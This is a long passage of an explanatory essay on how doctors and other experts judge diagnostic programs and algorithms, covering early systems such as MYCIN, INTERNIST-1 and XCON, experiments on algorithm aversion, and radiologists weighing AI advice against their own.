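The physicians did not demand perfection, which is evidence against the idea that they dismissed medical programs for being imperfect. However, they were rating an imaginary program and might have reacted differently to a real mistake. Their main demand was for explanations, which does not imply a low opinion of a program's accuracy. A physician responsible for a patient needs some way to recognise bad advice, and she can't tell from a program's good average score whether a particular piece of advice is sound.

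Fear of lawsuits does not seem to have been a major obstacle. On average, the physicians thought it somewhat unlikely that these programs would cause serious legal and ethical problems such as malpractice claims. They were more worried about government control, higher costs and patients blaming the program for mistakes. They also did not expect the programs to reduce the need for specialists, so fear for their jobs is a weak explanation too.

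The sample was probably more enthusiastic than the profession. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing. The rest came from a group of Stanford faculty and local doctors, of whom only 41% replied. Physicians in private practice expected less benefit from the programs than academics did. After the course had taught them what such programs might do, half of the people who took it filled in the questionnaire again, and the average demand they placed on the programs had risen from 0.44 to 0.72.

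Teach and Shortliffe did not ask physicians how accurate they thought existing programs were. Their survey can therefore rule out some explanations for why physicians didn't use these programs, but it can't show whether physicians underrated MYCIN or any other program.

### De Dombal's program for abdominal pain

In Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues developed a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. It calculated probabilities from the records of earlier patients instead of using a specialist's rules, so it was not strictly an expert system and was more like the formulas that psychologists had been testing. But it had the same practical problems as MYCIN, and doctors tested it on far more patients.

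The calculation used Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have appendicitis and the other 60 have pain that will go away by itself. One symptom occurs in 75% of the first group and 25% of the second, or 30 and 15 patients. Among patients with this symptom, the chance of appendicitis is therefore 30 out of 45, or 67%. If a second symptom occurs in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, about 18 and 3 patients will have both, and the chance rises to 86%. This step assumes that the two symptoms occur independently within each group. If they tend to appear together, the calculation counts some of the same evidence twice.

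In 1971, the team compared the program with surgeons on 304 patients at Leeds General Infirmary. They entered the findings of the registrar, a surgeon in training, and hid the program's answer from the people treating the patient. The program was right in 91.8% of cases. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6%, often some hours later, when the diagnosis had become easier. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior clinicians identified 75.

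Despite those figures, surgeons did not adopt the program at once. Its results elsewhere were less impressive. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a trial in eight British centres with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The program's own diagnosis was right in 68% of the cases where it could be checked. Adding the cases that doctors had considered too obvious to enter would have raised this to just over 70%. The doctors entering the findings were more junior than those in the original study, which may explain part of the drop.

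Doctors still did much better after the system arrived. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% afterwards. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. The computer accounts for only part of this improvement, because doctors also received a structured form listing what to ask and record. In the hospitals that tried the parts of the system separately, initial accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone and to 64.8% with the form and computer together, so more than half of the improvement came with the form. The trial compared different periods instead of assigning patients at random, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed too.

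*How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) raised more serious doubts about the program. At three Scottish hospitals, it was right in 48% to 59% of cases, and an amended version was right in 56% to 62%. Clinicians were right in 65% of the 6,962 cases. Sutton concluded that programs of this type had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. The accuracy figures alone do not justify that conclusion, because a program that is less accurate than doctors may still help them by making them examine patients more carefully or consider another diagnosis. The figures do show that the program's success in Leeds was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

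A surgeon who read that the program was 91.8% accurate in Leeds might have guessed that it would be about 60% accurate in her own hospital. She would have seemed to underrate it by about 30 points, but in Scotland her guess would have been about right. A surgeon there who expected 91.8% would have greatly overrated the program.

Doctors who had the program mostly used it. In the eight-centre trial, doctors and research assistants ran it in about three quarters of the cases where Adams and colleagues had encouraged its use, though the assistants did much of this work. Of the 76 users who answered a survey, about 30% said it took too much time when they were busy, and four disapproved of it on principle, but about 94% thought it should be more widely available. The users had a fairly high opinion of the program, so underrating does not explain their complaints. Nobody seems to have asked doctors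 in other hospitals how accurate they expected it to be.

### INTERNIST-1 and QMR

INTERNIST-1 was more ambitious than the other medical programs because it covered most of internal medicine. The computer scientist Harry Pople developed it at the University of Pittsburgh with Jack Myers, a physician famous for solving difficult cases. By 1982, it included more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 symptoms, signs and test results. Although Pople had studied how Myers reasoned, Myers and his students took most of the medical facts from published research.

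The program gave every possible disease a score. It used one number for how strongly a finding suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had that finding. Jaundice, for example, suggests alcoholic hepatitis only weakly, so it added 4 points to the disease's score. About half of patients with alcoholic hepatitis have jaundice, so its absence subtracted 7. A disease also lost points for each of the patient's findings that it could not explain. The program compared the highest-scoring disease with the alternatives and requested more information until it could choose between them.

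*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 difficult cases that a medical journal had published for teaching. The program did about as well as clinicians at the hospital where the patients were treated, and worse than the experts the journal had invited to discuss the cases. Miller and colleagues concluded that it was not reliable enough to use with patients. It sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong cause, and it couldn't explain its reasoning.

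INTERNIST-1 was also very inconvenient to use. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference* (Miller, 2010), one of its developers recalls that a single case took 60 to 90 minutes and that users needed an account on a research computer at Stanford. Underrating explains none of the failure to adopt INTERNIST-1, because the people who knew it best thought it was not ready and very few doctors could have used it anyway.

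Miller also came to think that the program offered the wrong kind of help. It took in the whole case and returned an answer, but most clinicians keep some of their diagnostic ability even when a case is hard. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues turned the same medical knowledge into Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, which ran on a personal computer. A doctor could ask which diseases fitted a few puzzling findings, or which findings would count against a diagnosis she suspected, and get an answer in seconds or minutes.

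QMR solved the speed problem, but its diagnoses were still uneven. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared it with Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel. Each program ranked possible diagnoses for 105 difficult cases prepared by ten expert clinicians. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%. On average, only 19% to 37% of the suggestions were relevant, so a doctor had to read through many poor ones. The programs also missed more than half of the diagnoses the experts considered reasonable.

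However, each program suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of. QMR's long lists gave doctors good evidence that it was poor at diagnosis, but a doctor who also concluded that it could not help her would have underrated it as an assistant. Such underrating could explain why some doctors ignored the program, but Berner and colleagues measured the programs' performance, not doctors' opinions of them. They recommended the programs only for physicians who could recognise the useful suggestions and ignore the rest.

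In *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, Pople gives a different explanation for why doctors were slow to adopt diagnostic programs. He argues that most of the programs assumed a well-defined problem with a known set of possible answers. A physician with a puzzling patient often has to work out what the problem is before she can compare answers. On this view, doctors correctly saw that the programs left out a difficult part of their job. A program that considers a fixed list of diseases also cannot diagnose one that is not on the list, which helps explain brittleness, the tendency of a program to fail on cases its builders did not foresee.

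Upkeep was another problem. INTERNIST-1's medical knowledge had taken 15 person-years to compile by 1982, and Miller puts the eventual total for the project at about 50. To add a disease, a volunteer usually spent two to four weeks reading 50 to 250 articles, and the team then had to keep the entry up to date. Myers concentrated on the signs of diseases because these change slowly, while recommended treatments can change within a few years.

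### XCON at Digital Equipment

The best-known success was an industrial system, XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital sold computers in a huge number of combinations, and its technicians had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts and plan how everything would fit together. Digital began using XCON for this work around 1980. By the late 1980s, the company estimated that XCON and related programs were saving it about $40 million a year.

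Several of the obstacles that stopped medical programs were absent or smaller for XCON. Digital designed the parts itself, so its engineers could say which ones worked together. The order already listed most of the facts the program needed. Mistakes were also easier to identify than in medicine, where specialists often disagreed about the right treatment. If XCON left out a cable, someone would find that the computer could not be assembled, and an engineer could correct the rule.

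Digital also paid for XCON, received the savings and employed the people who used it. A hospital could not order independent physicians to follow a computer's advice. Even if some technicians underrated XCON, managers could count its errors and decide to keep it. Digital could adopt the program without convincing every expert, so its adoption is weak evidence about expert opinion.

The savings depended on constant maintenance. Digital kept introducing new products, and XCON grew from under a thousand rules to roughly ten thousand. Staff had to change about 40% of them every year. With ten thousand rules, that is about 4,000 changes a year, or 16 every working day, and changing one rule can make the program fail on a case it used to handle correctly. Digital could justify a permanent maintenance team because XCON handled so many orders. MYCIN's developers had struggled to fund even the expansion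 of its rules, and no hospital was relying on it.

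## How a visible mistake changes trust in a machine

The physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey did not insist on a program that never made an error, but they were judging an imaginary one. People may be less tolerant when they watch a real program make a mistake. Psychologists have tested this by showing participants how a machine and a person perform, then asking which they want to rely on when accuracy earns money. Most participants were students or paid online volunteers, so the results apply to domain experts only if experts react the same way.

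### The original experiments

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five experiments. In three, participants played the role of a university admissions officer. They read eight facts about real business students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile in a ranking that combined grades, classmates' respect and later career success. In the other two, participants predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same kinds of facts.

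The first experiment randomly divided 361 people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts, a third did both, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose once whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

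The model made many mistakes, but it was more accurate than the participants. Its forecasts of student success correlated with the outcomes at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for theirs. In the airline task, the participants' average error was nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and the human forecaster perform, and 83% of them saw the model do better.

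Even so, watching the model made people less likely to choose it in all four experiments that varied what they saw, and most people who had watched it bet on the human. Going by the published test statistics, the effect was weaker in the two airline experiments, where the model's lead was much wider, but it still appeared in the larger one, which had 1,036 participants. In that experiment, among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right, 63% chose it without having watched it, compared with 55% of those who had.

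Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, confidence in the model was 3.0 to 3.2 among people who had not watched it and 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. People's confidence in themselves hardly changed after practice, although their mistakes were larger than the model's. Watching the model lowered confidence in it in all four experiments, while watching the human clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after seeing the same mistake. Part of the difference may be due to people starting out with more confidence in the model, which left more room for it to drop.

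### Rejecting a model without underrating it

People in the first experiment also estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth. They gave these estimates after choosing between the forecasters, so they may have adjusted them to justify the choice. The payments show the actual rates.

| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
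|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

Every group overrated the model, and watching its mistakes made their estimates more accurate. The people who saw both forecasters expected the model to beat them by about five points on average, and the real gap was four. Most of them still bet on themselves, so they showed algorithm aversion even though, as a group, they did not underrate the algorithm.

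The larger airline experiment is harder to interpret because people who had seen both forecasters underrated the model on one measure and greatly overrated it on another. They thought the model missed a state's true rank by 6.5 places on average, when it missed by about 4.3. People who had seen neither forecaster guessed 5.1, so watching the mistakes made the estimate worse. But the people who had seen both also expected the model to get about 16 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six.

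In the airline results, every group thought the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast. That doesn't fit the suggestion by some earlier writers that people reject formulas because they want a perfect forecast and think only a human could make one. People did believe that humans are better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That was a poor reason to choose themselves in these experiments, because they got no feedback during the paid forecasts and so couldn't learn from them.

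### Letting people adjust the answer

The same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, then tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

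The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a later experiment, 47% of participants chose a model they could not adjust, 71% chose one they could adjust by up to ten percentiles, and 68% chose one they could adjust by up to two. Those with the two-percentile limit moved the forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average.

Someone who thought the model was hopeless would gain very little from being allowed to move its forecasts by two points. In the first three experiments, people also gave similar estimates of the model's accuracy whether or not they could adjust it, but made very different choices. Much of their reluctance to use the model must therefore have come from giving up control.

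Being able to adjust the model's forecasts also affected how people reacted to errors. In a fourth experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts with the model's help and then learned how large the errors had been. Only those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged became significantly less satisfied and less confident, although they had the smallest errors. For the next round, 12% of this group chose to rely on the model alone, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust its forecasts.

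### Replications and exceptions

Prahl and Van Swol found a similar reaction to a machine's mistake in an experiment described in *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021). People made 14 forecasts about managing surgical operations, with advice that was good until the sixth forecast, when it was bad. Afterwards, people who thought the advice came from a computer cut their use of it more than people who thought it came from a person.

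Renier and colleagues analysed the reactions of 709 people to a story about a man who was wrongly refused a job or a mortgage. People found the mistake less acceptable and felt more negatively about it when an algorithm made it than when a human did. But they blamed the algorithm less than they blamed a human, perhaps because it seems odd to blame a machine. It made no difference how badly the mistake hurt the man, or whether they had read that the algorithm was usually better than humans.

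People's reaction to a mistake can depend more on the kind of mistake than on whether a person or a machine made it. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, a 2026 conference paper by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, compared blatant mistakes with others that were just as wrong but harder to spot. The blatant mistakes put people off more, whether a statistical model or a language model made them. People avoided another person who made a blatant mistake in much the same way. One of the paper's four experiments directly replicated an influential earlier study, and blatant mistakes seemed to contribute to the aversion there too.

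The penalty can also disappear when people can fairly compare the AI with a human. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants who learned that an AI and a human forecaster had made equally large errors did not abandon the AI. They abandoned it when its error was larger than they expected from a human, not merely when it was larger than they expected from the AI.

The effect of a mistake also depends on what counts as normal practice. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) told participants about a college where either human officers or an algorithm had handled admissions for ten years. In a test, one of the two failed to spot 16 of 30 students who never graduated. Participants rated how serious and worrying this was, from 1 to 6.

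| Usual method at the college | The algorithm's mistakes | The human's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| An algorithm | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The gap shrank from about 0.8 to 0.3, mostly because people judged the human more harshly. In most professions the usual method is still a human expert, so a new system's mistakes will tend to look worse than the same mistakes made by a colleague.

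Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, argue that the standard experiment exaggerates aversion to algorithms because people become attached to a forecast they have worked on. In a business planning task, they gave practitioners two ready-made forecasts, one from a person and the other from either a second person or an algorithm. The practitioners then made their own forecast using both, and they showed very little aversion to the algorithm. Attachment probably explains part of the original result, but not all of it. In one of the five 2015 experiments, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Watching the model forecast still made them less likely to choose it, though they were more willing to bet on it than people choosing between the model and themselves.

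Kotzian and colleagues did find something closer to underrating. The practitioners were more likely to notice that one forecaster had a better record than the other when the better one was human. An algorithm needed a larger lead before they saw it as superior.

A meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) covered consumers' reactions to AI, whether or not they had seen it fail. It combined 440 results from about 76,000 people over two decades. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to humans by 0.21 standard deviations, a small difference. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of people judging a human would give a higher rating than the average person judging an AI. Zehnle and colleagues also found that reactions depend strongly on context, are changing quickly, and often result from how researchers set up the study. In some experiments, people prefer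 the machine. Logg and colleagues, for example, found that people favoured advice from algorithms over advice from other people.

Very little of this research tested domain experts. The practitioners in Kotzian and colleagues' study come closest. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the general public failed to follow correct advice from an algorithm at almost the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%). But cadets are still in training, and failing to follow advice is not the same as losing trust after a mistake. In one of Müller-Trede and colleagues' experiments, boosting participants' expertise weakened the effect of blatant mistakes. This hints that specialists might react less strongly, but an experiment of this kind can't give participants a specialist's years of practice.

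### Why an absurd mistake counts for so much

Dreyfuss and Raux explain the strong effect of absurd mistakes on trust with a model they call human projection, in which people expect a machine to find hard what people find hard. The model begins with how people judge one another. Each person has a level of ability and each problem a level of difficulty. More capable people do better on every problem, and everyone does worse on harder ones. The model also assumes that failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

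Suppose a strong student fails 2% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student fails 20% of easy problems and 90% of hard ones. The weak student is ten times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem but only one and a half times as likely to fail a hard one, so a teacher is right to worry when a student fails an easy problem.

People then apply this reasoning to a machine, using a mistaken idea of which problems are easy for it. In the model, their idea is a mixture:

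perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine.

The number λ is the degree of projection. When λ is 0, people judge correctly what is hard for the machine, and when it is 1, they judge the machine as they would a person. Suppose 5% of people fail a problem that machines of this type fail 40% of the time. With λ at 0.8, an observer expects machines to fail it about 12% of the time. When one does fail, the observer takes this as a sign of a poor machine, though even a good machine would often fail that problem.

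Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with their school mathematics problems, on which ChatGPT's success had no relation to human difficulty. On average, 911 participants gave it an 80% chance of being right, close to its real score of 82%. But they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. These overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out in the average.

Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their prediction for another. Failure on an easy problem lowered their expectations more than failure on a hard one, by about five percentage points according to the fitted trend. The difference was about twice as large when they judged a person instead. Success on a hard problem also raised their expectations of ChatGPT more than success on an easy one.

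The researchers saw larger effects in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat and one about the best baby food are both useless, but the second is much stranger. About 900 parents and expectant parents saw real exchanges in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were about equally useless, but some participants saw the stranger kind. Their opinion of the chatbot's performance fell 80% further than the other group's. When offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so a few strange ones were a poor guide to its quality.

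People may project less onto a machine that seems less human. In the experiment where people chose between a human and an AI sixty times, the best policy was to use the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the AI was humanlike and had a name, 55% of participants settled on that policy, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box".

Projection could affect a radiologist who sees a program miss a fracture that any student would notice. She would be right to doubt a student who missed it, and she may have judged students this way for years. But the same rule will mislead her about the program if its misses have little to do with what students find hard. An absurd mistake may also become more irritating as the rest of a system's work improves.

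### From one answer to the next

Vafa and colleagues studied how people extend a single result to other questions, which they call the human generalisation function. Their participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, before and after seeing its answer to another. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and literature.

People changed their estimate when the questions seemed related, but for most randomly chosen pairs they left it the same. For example, someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to do elementary mathematics, but infer nothing about how well it would answer questions on Japanese literature. The changes were regular enough that a small language model could learn to predict many of them from the text of the questions.

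Because of this habit, people can get worse results from a more capable model. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that never make a mistake in arithmetic. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user correctly decides to trust the first model only with arithmetic, and it gets every problem right. The same user decides that the second model is good at all mathematics. If the user gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong.

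The user could also make the opposite mistake. If the user's first calculus question to the second model were a single-variable problem, the user would see it fail and might never give it the harder problems it can solve. Whether people overrate or underrate an uneven system can therefore depend on which of its answers they see first.

### Whether the penalty is irrational

Losing some confidence after a mistake is reasonable, because a mistake is evidence. Suppose a doctor is trying out a diagnostic system that errs on either 10% or 30% of cases, and she starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely. The system gets its first case wrong. A mistake is three times as likely at a 30% error rate as at 10%, so the odds are now 3 to 1 that she has the worse system. The error rate she should expect rises from 20% to 25%.

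She then tries the system on 20 more cases, and it gets two wrong. Each error again multiplies the odds in favour of the worse system by three. Each correct answer favours the better system, but only by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, so it takes more than four correct answers to make up for one error. Together, the two errors and 18 correct answers favour the better system by

(1/3)² × (0.9/0.7)¹⁸ ≈ 10.2.

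Combining this with the earlier odds of 3 to 1 against the better system gives odds of about 3.4 to 1 in its favor. She should now expect an error rate of about 15%.

Her first reaction and her later change of mind were both correct. She would have been wrong to ignore the 20 later cases or to give the first error extra weight because she remembered it best. If she had stopped using the system after one case, her odds would have stayed at 3 to 1 for the worse system, and no later success could have corrected them.

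This reasoning can also justify losing more confidence in a machine than in a colleague after the same mistake. If the doctor has worked with a colleague for ten years and knows that he errs on 20% of cases, she learns almost nothing from one more error. She knows much less about the system, so each case should change her opinion more. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* similarly concludes that its participants revised their views of the AI and the human "quite rationally" when they learned how accurate each had been.

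It is harder to defend people who saw both forecasters make a series of predictions and then chose the less accurate one. Some had a good excuse, because in the first of the 2015 experiments about a third of those who saw both had done at least as well as the model during practice. But the effect remained in that experiment when Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at people who had seen the model do better. Those people had direct evidence against their choice. They might have valued control or enjoyed making their own forecasts, but the choice was likely to cost them money.

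A serious argument on the other side is that a machine's errors may repeat. Tariq and colleagues list this among the reasons researchers have suggested for distrust of algorithms. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients, and 50 of them take a drug that changes how a disease looks. A doctor who knows about the drug but sometimes forgets to check for it might miss the disease in five of the 50. A program whose training left out the drug might miss it in all 50, and so might every copy of the program in other hospitals. One such error is therefore strong evidence about how the program will do on the next patient who takes the drug, but weak evidence about how it will do on the other 950.

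The calculation above assumed that each case was a separate test. If the 20 later cases were ten pairs of near-copies, and the system always got both cases in a pair right or both wrong, the two errors would count as one and the 18 correct answers as nine. The doctor's odds would then be about even instead of 3.4 to 1 in favor of the better system. She would need more varied cases before she could dismiss the first mistake.

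Evaluators can measure how far errors spread. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, a language model's error could recur nearly every time on the same question, but it usually did not spread to closely related ones. A doctor who sees a language model make a strange mistake can check this by giving it the same case again, then several similar ones. If it fails them all, she has found a real weakness, but if it fails only the original case, she has much less reason to distrust the rest of its work.

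## How experts weigh a machine's answer against their own

A doctor who retests a system after a strange mistake already knows that it was wrong. More often, an expert knows only that the system's answer differs from hers, and she has to decide which answer is wrong. The obvious way is to compare the system's answer with what she believes, but this check becomes less reliable as the system improves.

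### Marking the machine with one's own answers

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system read the same 100 scans and say whether a tumour is present. The radiologist is wrong on 25 scans and the system is wrong on 18, including 12 scans that both get wrong.

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 69 | 6 | 75 |
| Radiologist wrong | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

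The radiologist and the system disagree on 19 of 100 scans. If she uses her own answers as the key, she marks the system wrong on all 19, although it is right on 13 of them. She also marks it right on the 12 scans that both got wrong, and she finds no errors of her own. So she sees a 19% error rate for the system and none for herself, though the system is 7 percentage points more accurate than she is.

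Her estimate of the system's accuracy is only one point too low, because the 13 correct answers that she marks wrong nearly cancel the 12 wrong answers that she marks right. They stop cancelling as the system improves. If a new version errs on only eight scans, six of which she also gets wrong, she and the system will disagree on 21. If a later version never errs, they will disagree on all 25 scans that she gets wrong. So as the real error rate falls from 18% to zero, the rate she sees rises from 19% to 25%.

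Experts seem to test a machine's answer against their own knowledge, even though few think they are infallible. A biopsy or a colleague may show a radiologist that the machine was right, but many experts rarely get that kind of feedback. In *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 physicians who had just used ChatGPT on three mock cases. The physicians said they filtered its output, and how far they trusted an answer depended on what they already knew. This works well for catching an answer that contradicts something the physician is right about, but it can't show her where she is mistaken.

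An experiment with dermatologists shows how large the distortion could be. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw an AI system's answer and cited sources, and could then change their own answer. Only the AI was right in 171 of the 736 cases, and only the physician was right in 48. If the physicians had graded the AI against their own first answers, they would have counted at least 219 errors, or 30%. The published counts imply that the AI made 92, or 12.5%. The researchers did not ask the physicians how accurate they thought the AI was, so the 30% is what this grading would produce and may not match what they believed.

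### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how much someone defers to advice. The person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and makes a final estimate. Then

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk at 40%, sees a system's estimate of 70%, and revises hers to 49%. She has moved 9 of the 30 points between the two estimates, so her weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

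The best weight depends on how accurate the two sources are. Suppose neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. If the expert's typical error is *e* and the machine's is *m*, the weight that makes the final estimate most accurate is

e² ÷ (e² + m²).

Two equally good sources should therefore get equal weight, 0.5 each. An expert whose errors are typically twice as large as the machine's should give the machine's estimate a weight of 0.8. If her errors and the machine's also tend to go in the same direction, her estimate adds less. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, she should use the machine's estimate alone.

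People usually give advice too little weight, whoever it comes from. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people give another person's advice an average weight of about 0.30 to 0.35, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it fully, and that they lose accuracy by not moving further. In a series of experiments, people received identical advice with different labels. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Those told it came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those told it came from other people.

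Even 0.45 may be too low. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. An average of so many guesses is much better than one guess, so Logg and colleagues argue that the right weight for the advice was 1, but participants gave it 0.34. They gave a single person's advice 0.24 when the right weight was 0.5. They therefore gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the person's, but underweighted it by a larger margin.

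A low weight of advice can mean that someone overrates herself rather than underrates the adviser. In another experiment in the series, people chose whether an algorithm's estimate or a human's would decide their bonus, before they had seen either perform. When the human estimate came from another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the human estimate was their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, at 3.8 and 3.7 out of 5, but people were more confident in themselves than in a stranger.

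### Why people who know more take less advice

Experts have better reason than the public to trust their own judgment, but that confidence can become a handicap when a simple rule does even better. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) tested this with baseball in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*. Participants first took a quiz on the rules of baseball (the experiment is described in Sieck and Arkes, 2005, *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*). They then saw three players for each of 19 years and tried to pick the one who had won the Most Valuable Player award. They knew each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and team standing, and the researchers told them that always picking the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time.

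People who had done badly on the quiz used the rule more and picked more winners than people who had done well, but those who had done well were more confident in their picks. They knew exactly how good the rule was, so they had little excuse for underrating it. They probably thought they could beat its 75% accuracy.

This result alone can't show that overconfidence caused the neglect, because the knowledgeable participants may also have enjoyed making their own picks. Sieck and Arkes therefore tried to change people's confidence. Students read five facts about each person in a series and judged whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could look up an equation's answer, which was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did, and they did worse than the equation. Two experiments with feedback failed to reduce their overconfidence. A third reduced it by giving students stronger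 feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Those students then relied more on the equation and made better judgments, so at least some of the neglect came from overconfidence.

Logg and colleagues compared professionals with the public more directly. They recruited 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them for the government, and 301 people online. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. Everyone then saw the same advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to people.

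The public gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 0.30 typical in this research. Their final forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it was labeled as coming from people.

That experiment is the clearest evidence that experience can make people worse at using a machine's advice, but it rests on three forecasts. In one of them, the advice gave a 12% chance to sanctions that a government did impose, so the professionals lost little by ignoring it. The two groups also differed in more than expertise, since the professionals were older and 67 of the 70 were men. The professionals discounted human advice too, so the experiment doesn't show that they had a low opinion of algorithms in particular.

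### Radiologists and an AI that reads the same image

The national security professionals were forecasting unfamiliar events from a few lines of text. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied experts on a task much closer to their daily work. They hired 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image. At other times they also saw the AI's probability for each possible disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's reason for the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

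Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers used the pooled judgments of five experienced chest radiologists as the answer key. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than almost two thirds of the participants. Yet seeing its predictions did not make the participants more accurate on average.

The radiologists moved their own probability estimates clearly towards the AI's predictions, which improved their readings when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. AI help also improved their readings of cases they were unsure about and worsened their readings of cases they were sure about.

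Agarwal and colleagues compared these changes with what a perfect reasoner would have done, using each radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without the AI. Two errors best explained the results. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two sources of information as independent when they overlapped.

How much an AI's answer should change an expert's estimate depends on whether their evidence overlaps. Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist notices a shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, so the odds of pneumonia are 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI also estimates 75%. If the AI used separate evidence, such as a blood test, the radiologist should multiply the odds by three again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI relied on the same shadow, the radiologist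 should stay at 75%, because moving to 90% would count the shadow twice.

In the researchers' model, a radiologist who only gives the AI too little weight still benefits from it, though less than she could. Ignoring the overlap can therefore explain why some readings got worse, but underweighting can't. Too little trust in the AI is only half of the explanation, and simply urging the radiologists to trust it more could have made the double counting worse.

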